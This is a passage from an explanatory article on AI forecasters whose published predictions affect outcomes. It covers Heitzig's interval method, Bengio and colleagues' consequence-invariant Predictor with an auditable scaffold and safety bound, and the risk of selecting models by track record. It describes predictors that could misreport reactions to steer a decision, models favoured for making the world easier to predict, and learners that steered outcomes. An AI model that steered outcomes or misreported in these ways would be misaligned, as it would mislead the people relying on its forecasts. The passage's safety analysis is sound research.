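The interval can also be wide when only one forecast is self-consistent. The lender's only self-consistent score is 16%, but the interval is 8% to 16%, because Heitzig counts giving no forecast as an option and so always includes the baseline. Similarly, the underdog election had only one correct forecast, 50%, but its interval is 45% to 60%. A lender that wanted one number to set an interest rate would be better off with the single forecast.

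(Heitzig also describes a variant that has to include every number that would come true by itself. It treats the founder's three possible forecasts alike, but its answer is 10% to 90%.)

Finding the smallest set requires knowing how people would react to answers the oracle has never given. Even if it reports only ranges with whole percentages at each end, there are 5,151 possible answers besides silence, and publishing one reveals only the reaction to that answer. The simpler case covered by the interval theorem requires only the baseline and the reactions to single numbers. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the reactions to the other answers.

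This is also the design's weakest point as a safeguard, because a predictor could influence the founder by misreporting the reactions instead of the final answer. Reporting a baseline of 78% as 82% would change the range from 10–78% to 82–90%, even if the oracle followed the rule exactly. Heitzig therefore wants a separate search to find the answer and one system, trained only for accuracy, to predict reactions, so his design depends on that training producing an honest predictor.

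### Keeping results out of training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this, building on the earlier proposal for a Scientist AI without goals. Its central part, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and a prior, which is how plausible each explanation was before the data came in. The data record "somebody claimed X" separately from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.

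Training must be consequence-invariant, which means the developer must not reward, penalise, rank or select any version of the Predictor because of what its deployed answers cause, whether those effects are observed, predicted or desired. The Predictor can still learn about consequences. For example, training may penalise it for misjudging whether a forecast would start a bank run, but may not penalise it because its own forecast started one.

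For questions about its own influence, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a given number. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a self-consistent number, meaning one that the Predictor would still give if the system published it. In the bank run, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published, the scaffold finds all three and has to pick one by a written rule that people can audit. The rule could be to publish the forecast with the least predicted harm, which is 10% here. If no number is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

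So the whole system may still steer the outcome, but people decide how and can inspect the decision. Heitzig suggests his smallest-set rule for this step because it involves no judgement about which outcome is better. A newspaper choosing between calm and a bank run probably ought to make that judgement. But if depositors learn that the newspaper always publishes the calmest consistent figure, they may stop believing it, and then the figure may no longer be consistent.

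The proposal also responds to Rubi and Johannes's worry that a model can't learn from historical data how to treat its own influence. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which published predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data.

### What the safety bound says

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with withholding every answer. They assume the scaffold has a guardrail that blocks any answer that would raise those odds too much by the Predictor's own estimate. A dangerous Predictor must therefore underestimate how much its answers raise the odds of harm.

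At any point in training, the chance of having a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any loss level, among those that training might start from. The second is the largest factor by which training can raise the share at any loss level. For example, if at each loss level at most one in a million starting Predictors is dangerous, and training raises this share at most a hundredfold, the chance is at most one in 10,000.

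The proof takes a few lines, and nearly everything depends on whether the two numbers are small. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, neither can be calculated directly in practice. Their argument that both are small relies on several assumptions:

- The harm requires many coordinated errors, so very few Predictors would make the right combination by chance.
- Without feedback from results, training has no direct reason to favour those few.
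- Nobody chose the data or the prior in order to bring about a particular outcome.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the first of these with a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 risky replies each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say the theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure alone shouldn't reassure anybody. If a single false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%.

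Their argument also applies poorly to bank runs, because it concerns harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and one published forecast may be enough to start a run. If so, protection has to come from the training condition and the scaffold's rule rather than from the rarity of coordinated errors.

Bengio and colleagues say their bound also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, attacks through malicious questions, several Predictors interacting, or systems that use a Predictor to act. The bound measures danger by what the data and prior imply, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor that ignores the hazard counts as safe. They also can't rule out that the network contains knowledge that doesn't appear in its verbal output.

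The training condition has gaps. Bengio and colleagues express it mathematically as a symmetry: training shouldn't distinguish between futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. In one of their examples, an object moves a step left or right each round, and any forecast that gives a step to the right a probability between 25% and 75% comes true. The symmetry rules out a Predictor that pushes the object from both sides towards a point five steps to the right, but it allows one that pushes it back towards the centre, because that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped. How the mathematical condition relates to the plain ban on feedback is still an open question.

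### Choosing the next model by its track record

A developer who follows the training rules could still defeat their purpose by keeping whichever model predicted best after deployment. This would favour models that make the world easier to predict, like the exaggerating model in the coin example. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid it and require any choice between versions to depend on fixed data.

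Choosing once among a few candidates adds limited risk. If one candidate in a million is dangerous, choosing among ten gives at most a one in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous one, however bad the selection rule is. But if the developer repeats this for ten rounds, each time producing new candidates from the last winner, the risk could in the worst case grow tenfold each round. That is a factor of ten billion in total, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Population-based training works in roughly this way, and it made Krueger and colleagues' very simple learners steer.

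Bengio and colleagues still allow the developer to add outcomes observed after deployment to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records. If a lender announced a score of 8% and 12% of borrowers then defaulted, it could train its next model on those outcomes. It should also record the announced score, because without it the new model can't estimate how much of the 12% the score caused.

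The ban may lead a developer to keep a worse model, because live results are often the best evidence of which model works now. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, doesn't discuss this drawback in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". The developer can recover some of the lost evidence by comparing models on forecasts that nobody read before the outcome, since those forecasts can't have caused it. A harder problem is that customers may move to whichever company has the best published record, which no training rule can prevent.

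### What each design removes, and what is usable now

The three main designs would give the founder very different answers. The last row assumes that the scaffold's written rule prefers success.

| Design | What it removes | Answer to the founder | Her chance once people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The answer's influence on its own score | 40% | 31% |
| Smallest interval | The oracle's choice between answers | 10% to 40% | 22% |
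| Consequence-invariant training with a scaffold | Selection of models for the results they cause | 90% | 90% |

The Predictor and scaffold give the founder an accurate forecast and the best chance of success, but they also influence her company the most. This design is acceptable only if its users trust both the Predictor's estimates and the people who wrote the rule. A counterfactual oracle requires less trust, because an oracle that optimizes only for reward still does best by answering honestly. However, it gives the founder a less accurate forecast.

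An organisation could use a counterfactual oracle today for frequent questions with quick, checkable answers, if a missing forecast does little harm. The interval method is practical only where somebody has measured how people react, and few organisations have done this.

Developers can also adopt the central rule of consequence-invariant training now, by training and choosing forecasters only on questions whose outcomes the forecasts couldn't have affected. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this rule with the training of current frontier models, which rewards them for the effects of their answers. The full Scientist AI doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for it. Unlike most AI forecasters, their Predictor also wouldn't start from an existing language model. In July 2026, LawZero (2026)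 announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November.

Unread forecasts can also supply information that the other designs need. Suppose the app that forecasts journey times on rainy days hides its forecast from everyone on a few randomly chosen days. The trip takes 40 minutes on those days, but 35 when the app announces 40, because some drivers stay at home. If a forecast of 30 minutes deters nobody and the response is linear, each extra minute in the forecast shortens the trip by half a minute. The app can then calculate that a forecast of 36 minutes 40 seconds will come true, and publish it without rewarding any model for its effect on traffic.
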